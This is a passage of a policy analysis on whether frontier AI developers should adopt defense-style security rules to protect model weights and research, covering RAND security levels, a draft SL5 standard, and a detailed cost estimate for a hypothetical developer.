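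Without such a condition, existing rules on government information mostly do not cover private AI research. A developer's own notes on a new training method, for instance, are not CUI. Executive Order 13526 similarly limits classification to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. An official who learned of an alarming result at a private laboratory could not mark it Secret until the government gained control of the information, for example by paying for the work.

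The government reads the Atomic Energy Act as restricting nuclear weapons information even when a private person develops it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials keep a patent application secret, but an AI developer that guards its methods as trade secrets might never file one.

Export law already covers private work, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department applied it to model weights. Its AI diffusion rule covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies would have needed a license to send such weights to many countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced it would rescind the rule. It argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

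A revived rule would control who may receive the weights and where, but it would not necessarily set construction standards for a developer's secure room in California. Its effect on research staff would depend on whether it exempted deemed exports, as the 2022 chip controls did.

Foreign investment could also lead to security requirements for AI developers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can attach security conditions when a foreign investor gains control of a company, or gains certain rights, such as a board seat, in a sensitive technology business. Anthropic's September 2025 funding round included sovereign wealth funds from Qatar and Singapore, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI. A purely passive minority stake may fall outside the committee's authority. But a developer that wanted its own facility clearance would have to disclose these investors to DCSA,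 which could require a FOCI agreement.

### New laws and voluntary standards

Congress could avoid these limits by passing a law for AI developers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security programs in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to compare four approaches to AI:

| Approach | Who would have to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
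|---|---|---|---|
| New law with government inspections | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Security authorization for federal sales | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Developers that join | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment rather than on measurements. Under the first approach, a new institute in the Commerce Department could inspect developers, run its own simulated attacks and suspend operations that did not comply.

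A voluntary standard can also become binding, as NIST SP 800-171 did for defense contractors. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a standard for AI data centers that governments could later write into purchasing and export rules.

The government has started on the technical groundwork. In July, NIST published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The draft carries out a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for standards for high-security AI data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). It offers analysis and basic recommendations, so it is still far from an enforceable requirement.

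### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well a developer should protect its weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organization RAND (2024). They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company whose chief executive co-wrote it. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

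| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nevo and his colleagues based the scale on expert judgment, averaging experts' opinions of how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

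The study concentrates on model weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). At those 2024 figures, $78 million would pay for at least 15.6 trillion tokens of output.

The same scale lets readers compare developers' promises. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI for comparably dangerous models. Companies revise these policies often, so his comparison may be out of date.

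### Designs for the highest level

A nonprofit task force, working with security engineers from frontier developers, has made the most detailed public attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

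Under the draft, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves," each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed software could run in the enclaves, so researchers could not open a session to try new code on the weights and would experiment elsewhere on the isolated network.

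A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if other defenses failed. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the enclave can send out 1 megabyte per second, copying them out would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. A classified document would get through almost at once, so this defense suits weights much better than documents.

The limit also restricts how many people can use the model. If each user receives 50 tokens a second and a token takes four bytes, 1 megabyte per second is enough for 5,000 simultaneous users. A million users would need 200 megabytes per second, and at that rate a thief could copy the weights in under three hours. The sizes and speeds are invented, but any developer with a large public service would face this conflict.

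It is unclear how much of SL5 a developer could build today. Thiergart and colleagues point to gaps in current AI chips, whose makers do not design the security features to withstand physical attacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), by contrast, concludes that proven technology is sufficient. However, the RAND design only runs already-trained models, with fixed software and limited connections, and a developer that trains models needs far more flexibility. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions limit its general use.

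Less has been published on cost. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities, which the government would own, would cost tens of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown.

Security levels below SL5 may matter sooner. For a July workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft.

### How defense requirements translate to AI

The SL5 draft draws heavily on the rules for classified work, including ICD 705. The table lists each defense requirement beside its nearest counterpart in the draft.

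| Defense requirement | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Government marks information as classified | Developer designates sensitive models and secrets | The developer judges its own work |
| Accredited SCIF | Rooms built to parts of ICD 705 | A SCIF usually holds people and files, not thousands of machines |
| Approval by a government official | Approval by the developer's security chief or site security manager | No outside approval |
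| Personnel clearance | Five private sensitivity levels | No access to government investigative records |
| Safe for documents | Weight enclave | The weights must be in use to be worth anything |
| Authorized classified computer | Isolated network that runs approved software | Research needs constant changes to software and data |
| Need to know | Two people must approve sensitive operations on weights | Methods can leave in an employee's memory |

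The most important mismatch is that a company can lock a Secret drawing in a safe overnight and lose nothing, whereas model weights earn money only while they are loaded on running machines, and customers expect answers at any hour. The SL5 draft avoids this problem by covering internal use, on the assumption that a developer close to automating its own research will get more value from doing so than from serving customers. Until then, a developer that isolated its best model would give up selling it over the internet.

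The size of AI clusters creates other difficulties. Under the draft, only people at the highest sensitivity level could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Machines that handle the weights would need shielded racks that cut escaping signals to one ten-billionth of their power. Training across several sites might become impractical, because developers would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Ordinary security monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, according to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

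Private vetting is weaker than a security clearance. The draft calls for a "Private SF-86," modeled on the government questionnaire, plus interviews for the most sensitive jobs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough against foreign intelligence services and say developers may need the government's help. A private program also gives an employer no legal basis for reserving jobs for citizens. Nevo suggests exceptions in employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent.

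Research methods are the hardest asset to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these methods pass through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Their framework sets five levels of protection, with measures that include limits on remote work, travel and communication. An AI laboratory resembles a weapons program in this respect more than a data center does, because departing engineers can take valuable ideas with them however secure the building is.

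### Whether to borrow the defense model

Nevo argues that the market will not produce enough security. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the flaw doesn't affect the developer's profits until the war begins. A developer that spends heavily on protection also falls behind rivals that don't. Both arguments support a requirement for all developers, which would make competitors bear similar costs. Neither is a reason to model that requirement on the rules for classified information.

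The Commerce Department's reasons for withdrawing the 2025 weights rule are the main official argument against strict controls. Mitch and colleagues raise a similar concern that security mandates could slow innovation and shut out small firms.

Some evidence suggests that restricted systems slow people down. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a defense official's claim that 20 minutes with an AI model at home accomplished what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, which a developer could provide on its own isolated network.

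Delay is a more serious objection. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life. If an otherwise ready AI data center had to wait as long as contractors do for SCIF accreditation, the delay could cost more than many of the physical protections. A developer that approved its own rooms, as the SL5 draft allows, could avoid most of the wait but would lose the independent check.

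Nevo and the SL5 task force both propose preparing for SL5, the highest security level, without adopting it yet. The task force wants developers to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. That would be sensible if the threat is uncertain, and would spare researchers the daily restrictions in the meantime. But developers would have to spend much of the money before deciding to switch, because nobody can add a shielded building and redesigned chips in six months. They would face the same choice Larkfield faced about shielding its SCIF, on a far larger scale.

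## A cost estimate for a frontier AI developer

Calder, a hypothetical AI developer, has 3,000 technical staff and 2,000 other employees, and spends $10 billion a year on computing. Holding all of its research to rules like those for classified work would cost between about $370 million and $2.7 billion a year, mostly for computing. Clearing only a group of 300 people with access to its best model weights would cost $57 million to $332 million. The ranges are wide because providers do not disclose the premium for classified computing, which is the most important price in the estimate.

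### Three cases and one formula

The CMMC case puts the whole company under requirements like those for CUI. Nobody needs a clearance or a secure room. The case also assumes export controls on Calder's technology, so some foreign staff need licenses.

In the 300-person case, only a cleared group can access the weights of Calder's best unreleased models. These models run on an isolated cluster that uses $1 billion of the computing budget. Released models stay on ordinary servers.

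In the full-lab case, all 3,000 technical staff hold Top Secret clearances and work in SCIFs, and Calder does all its research and training on secured clusters. The calculation counts the whole $10 billion as spending on research and training. If Calder instead spent 40 percent of it serving customers from ordinary clusters, the compute premium would be 40 percent lower.

The same formula applies to each case:

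Annual cost = security labor + secure space ÷ years of use + compute premium + hiring delay + export and ownership compliance − recovery from customers

The compute premium covers everything that makes a secured cluster more expensive than an ordinary one, including guards, shielding, cleared technicians, idle machines and lost resale value.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC-style security, per employee per year | $3,000 | $10,000 | Assumed |
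| Cleared people per security employee | 30 | 10 | Assumed |
| Annual cost of a security employee | $250,000 | $250,000 | Based on ClearanceJobs pay data, doubled for overhead |
| Secure space per person | 150 sq ft | 150 sq ft | Assumed |
| Construction cost per square foot | $500 | $1,000 | Sourced: Plante Moran |
| Years of use | 10 | 10 | Assumed |
| Compute premium, CMMC case | 0% | 4.2% | High value sourced: GovCloud |
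| Compute premium, isolated $1 billion cluster | 5% | 25% | Assumed |
| Compute premium, full-lab case | 3% | 20% | Assumed |
| New hires as a share of the group | 20% | 60% | High value based on Anthropic's growth |
| Annual cost of a researcher | $500,000 | $1 million | Assumed |
| Work lost while waiting | 10% | 50% | Assumed |
| Wait for a Top Secret clearance | 243 days | 243 days | Sourced: ClearanceJobs |
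| Technical staff who need export licenses | 10% | 30% | Assumed |
| Wait for an export license | 62 days | 62 days | Sourced: Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Export compliance per affected employee | $4,560 | $4,560 | Earlier example, without waiting |
| Ownership agreement | $180,000 | $10 million | Assumed |

The high value for hiring is based on Anthropic's growth. Its headcount rose by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, 63 percent of the staff at the end of a year would be new even if nobody left.

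### The arithmetic

Plante Moran gives a construction cost of about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and says smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. At 150 square feet per person and $500 to $1,000 per square foot, 300 people need 45,000 square feet, which costs $22.5 million to $45 million to build. Space for 3,000 people costs $225 million to $450 million. Spread over ten years, the cost is $2.25 million to $4.5 million a year for the small group and $22.5 million to $45 million a year for the full lab. Actual costs could exceed the high estimates, since some SCIFs cost more than $1,000 per square foot.

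In the full-lab case, each percentage point of compute premium costs $100 million a year. A 3 percent premium costs $300 million a year, more than the most expensive secure space in the estimate, and a 20 percent premium costs $2 billion a year.

Hiring delay has its own formula:

Hiring delay = new hires × annual cost of a researcher × share of work lost × (243 ÷ 365)

For the full lab, the low value is 600 × $500,000 × 10% × (243 ÷ 365), or $20 million. The high value is 1,800 × $1 million × 50% × (243 ÷ 365), or $599 million. The high value is thirty times the low one because the estimate multiplies three uncertain inputs. In the CMMC case, only new hires who need an export license wait, and they wait 62 days.

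The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year, before any recovery from customers:

| Cost | CMMC case | 300-person case | Full-lab case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security labor | 15–50 | 2.5–7.5 | 25–75 |
| Secure space | 0 | 2.3–4.5 | 22.5–45 |
| Compute premium | 0–420 | 50–250 | 300–2,000 |
| Hiring delay | 0.5–46 | 2–60 | 20–599 |
| Export and ownership compliance | 1.4–4.1 | 0.2–10 | 0.2–10 |
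| Total | 17–520 | 57–332 | 368–2,729 |

In the CMMC case, the labor row also includes software and equipment. The other two cases have no licensing costs because everyone in the cleared group is a citizen. The cases are alternatives, but a developer that cleared 300 people and also protected the rest of the company would pay for both, minus any overlap.

A real developer would already be paying for some of this protection. The head of the SL5 Task Force estimated in a talk titled *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing RAND's SL2 or moving into SL3. If that is right, much of the $15 million to $50 million for CMMC-style security may already be in their budgets.

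The first year of the full-lab case would cost more, because the existing staff would need clearances too. If Calder could not keep them fully productive while they waited for clearances, it would have a one-time loss of another $100 million to $1 billion of work. It could avoid most of that loss by getting the clearances before the new rules took effect.

### Which input matters most

The compute premium is the largest cost in both clearance cases, at the low and high ends of the estimate. In the full-lab case, it makes up 82 percent of the low total and 73 percent of the high one. In the CMMC case, it is the largest cost only if secured computing costs more than ordinary computing. Otherwise, security labor is the largest.

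Other combinations of inputs can change the ranking of these costs. If Calder's compute premium were 3 percent but its hiring delay were at the high value, it would lose $599 million to waiting and pay $300 million extra for computing. The two costs are equal at a premium of about 6 percent. Hiring delay could cost more in a fully classified laboratory, which might have no unclassified research to give new hires. If they could do nothing useful while they waited, the high value would double to $1.2 billion. If all new hires received interim clearances after 30 days, the high value would fall to $74 million.

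Secure rooms would not be the main cost even if Calder could use them for only three years. They would then cost $75 million to $150 million a year, which is less than a 3 percent compute premium. If Calder used them for ten years, construction would have to cost about $6,700 per square foot for their annual cost to match that premium.

The formula leaves out any pay premium for cleared researchers. A 6 percent premium, calculated earlier as reasonable for an employee who stays four years, would add $90 million to $180 million in the full-lab case, more than security labor or secure space would. A 20 percent premium would add $300 million to $600 million, about as much as the lowest compute premium or the longest hiring delays would.

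Opening a new cluster late could also change the order. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the center's life, which exceeds the low total for the full-lab case in a single year. Calder would avoid this loss if it could approve its own buildings or start the approval process early enough.

### Researchers who cannot get clearances

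Only US citizens can hold clearances, and AI developers recruit heavily from abroad. The totals above exclude the value of research that non-citizens would have done.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Lawfare reports that non-citizens also earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields.

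Other studies use the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Among those at US institutions, 31 percent had US undergraduate degrees, 27 percent Chinese and 11 percent Indian. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the Chinese share of US-based authors rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Worldwide, 57 percent of the 2025 authors had Chinese degrees and 13 percent had US ones.

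None of these figures measures citizenship. Where a researcher earned a degree does not show whether they are now an American citizen or on a visa. Eighty-seven of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers that Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 still worked at US institutions six years later, and some may have become citizens in that time.

Developers do not publish the citizenship of their staff, but visa records offer a partial view. Between fiscal 2021 and 2026, the government approved 219 people to work for Anthropic on H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for specialized workers, according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. That equals about 4 percent of the company's 5,300 employees, but some of the 219 may have left, and the count excludes permanent residents and people on other visas. Anthropic had 59 certified H-1B applications in the second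 quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI had 63, up from 20, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H-1B visas*.

The table shows how different shares of non-citizens would affect Calder. The first two shares are assumptions. The third counts everyone in the 70 percent figure as a non-citizen, so it is almost certainly too high.

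| Share of technical staff who are not citizens | People who cannot hold clearances | Citizens who remain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 70% | 2,100 | 900 |

Calder could find 300 citizens in any of these cases, but they might not be the people it needs. If half the staff were citizens and citizenship were unrelated to specialty, only about 3 percent of five-person teams would be all citizens. Even if 80 percent of the staff were citizens, only about a third of these teams would be. Calder would have to either break up most of its teams or deny them access to the weights.

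Replacing 600 to 1,500 people with citizens would add a one-time cost of between $20 million and $499 million from hiring delays. That estimate covers only the time the replacements spend waiting, not the difference between an exceptional researcher and whoever takes the job. A recruiter quoted by Business Today called a $100,000 visa fee "a rounding error against the cost of not landing the right researcher," which suggests that the loss could be large but doesn't give a usable dollar figure. Anthropic also told investors that immigration limits could hurt its ability to recruit and keep highly qualified employees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*).

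A rule based on nationality can also disrupt a company that has no cleared staff. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not screen users by nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30.

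Private vetting could keep most foreign researchers in their jobs. Just Security recommends technology control plans in which most employees get only basic checks and the few who can move raw weights face much closer scrutiny. Even with these plans, Chinese nationals have no general exception from licensing for controlled technology, and developers might have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests.

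State law complicates this vetting. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must describe the inquiry, get the person's written consent and offer a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs agencies to work with willing AI companies on security and lists help with vetting as one option. If the government ran the sensitive checks itself, it could give developers a recommendation without disclosing the evidence.

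### Research speed

Security rules can slow research even if every researcher has a clearance. If 3,000 people each lose the ten minutes a day assumed earlier for leaving a SCIF, together they lose 120,000 hours over 240 working days, the working time of 60 full-time researchers. Multiplying those hours by salaries would give a dollar figure, but it would not account for discoveries Calder missed as a result.

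Waiting for approval could matter more. Because the SL5 draft's weight enclaves run only approved code, researchers would have to wait before using new code to adjust a model after training or study its internal workings. The effect on a series of experiments, each of which depends on the last, is easy to calculate:

Experiments per year = 365 ÷ (days to run one + days waiting for approval)

If an experiment takes three days to run, a one-day wait cuts the number of experiments by 25 percent, from 122 a year to 91. If it takes twenty days, the reduction is only 5 percent. Researchers who can run several experiments at once would lose less, and experiments outside the enclaves would face less delay.

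AI-written code may make the approval queue longer. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These are the company's own figures, from a document for investors, and more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Still, a team producing that much code could spend much of its time waiting if people had to review every change that touched the weights. Calder could shorten the wait by using AI to help with testing, but it would then have to protect that system from attack too.

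Outside data and software would also need checking. The SL5 draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes automated screening. People then review what the screening flags, or a large enough sample to check that the screening works. If 100,000 items arrived each day, the system flagged 1 percent, and each flagged item took five minutes to review, Calder would need about ten full-time reviewers. Calder could afford them, but researchers who needed a flagged item would have to wait for the review. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that existing screening tools are not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

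RAND suggests that the developer use only software it wrote itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that researchers at a frontier developer use a very large number of programs. Replacing or checking all of them could take years, so this cost depends heavily on how early the developer begins.

No published experiment appears to compare similar AI research teams with and without these restrictions. A developer could run one by moving a few teams to an isolated network for several months and comparing how many experiments they and similar teams outside it completed. Until then, any percentage given for lost research speed would be a guess.

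### Comparison with revenue and computing budgets

Calder is smaller than today's leading developers. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Its revenue in the same period was $33.2 billion. At that ratio, a developer that spent $10 billion on computing would have about $17.7 billion in revenue.

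| Case | Share of computing budget | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC | 0.2%–5.2% | 0.1%–2.9% |
| 300-person | 0.6%–3.3% | 0.3%–1.9% |
| Full-lab | 3.7%–27% | 2.1%–15% |

Government customers would pay little of this. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers were each worth at most $200 million in total. Even if Calder earned that amount in one year, the money would make up about 1.1 percent of its revenue for the year. If Calder could bill the government for the same share of its security costs, it would recover $4 million to $31 million that year in the full-lab case. It would have to raise other customers' prices to recover the rest, which would be easier if its competitors faced the same rules.

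Whether a developer could absorb the cost depends on its margins as well as its revenue. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's figures come from press accounts of an investor presentation, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarizes. The last row of the table adds the operating loss to revenue.

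| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied operating costs | $17.5 billion | About $20.9 billion |

Anthropic's nine-month spending on computing and infrastructure works out to about $25 billion a year. A premium of 3 to 20 percent on all of it would add $188 million to $1.25 billion to the company's costs each quarter. That would have made its third-quarter loss a third larger at the low end and more than tripled it at the high end. The same amounts would have increased OpenAI's much larger loss by about 2 to 11 percent.

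These budgets are growing too fast for any fixed estimate to stay current. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), but its third-quarter costs imply about $84 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in all of 2025 was only $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

Long contracts could make later security changes expensive. Anthropic has about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. A 1% premium on that half would cost about $4.5 billion. The suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, so much of the equipment may be in buildings that Anthropic does not control. A developer that expects stricter rules could negotiate the right to security upgrades before it signs.

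### Published estimates

The closest published figure for securing a frontier developer appears to be Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centers. It looks far higher than Calder's cost mainly because it includes the construction of entire data centers. Calder's compute premium is an annual figure that includes only the extra cost of security.

If the government built such a facility for $30 billion and used it for five years, it would cost $6 billion a year. Security would have to make up between 5 percent and a third of that to match Calder's compute premium of $300 million to $2 billion. Without a breakdown, it is impossible to tell whether Nevo expects a share in that range. His plan also includes quarterly simulated attacks by intelligence agencies and government research on more secure chips, neither of which is in Calder's costs. The government would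 own the facilities under his plan, so taxpayers might pay much of the construction cost that Calder would have to finance itself.

Official estimates for defense contractors are lower because they cover less. The Defense Department's estimate for a larger company at CMMC Level 3 comes to about $11 million a year over three years, compared with Calder's $15 million to $50 million for CMMC-style security. The department's estimate excludes the cost of meeting the Level 2 requirements.

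The 2017 contractor survey implies total security costs of about $4,800 per cleared employee, or $14.4 million a year for 3,000 people. Calder would spend $47.5 million to $120 million on security labor and secure space alone. Some of the difference comes from inflation and from choosing a larger security staff. The survey average also includes sites with older rooms and many employees who rarely handle classified material, whereas everyone on Calder's technical staff would work in a new SCIF.
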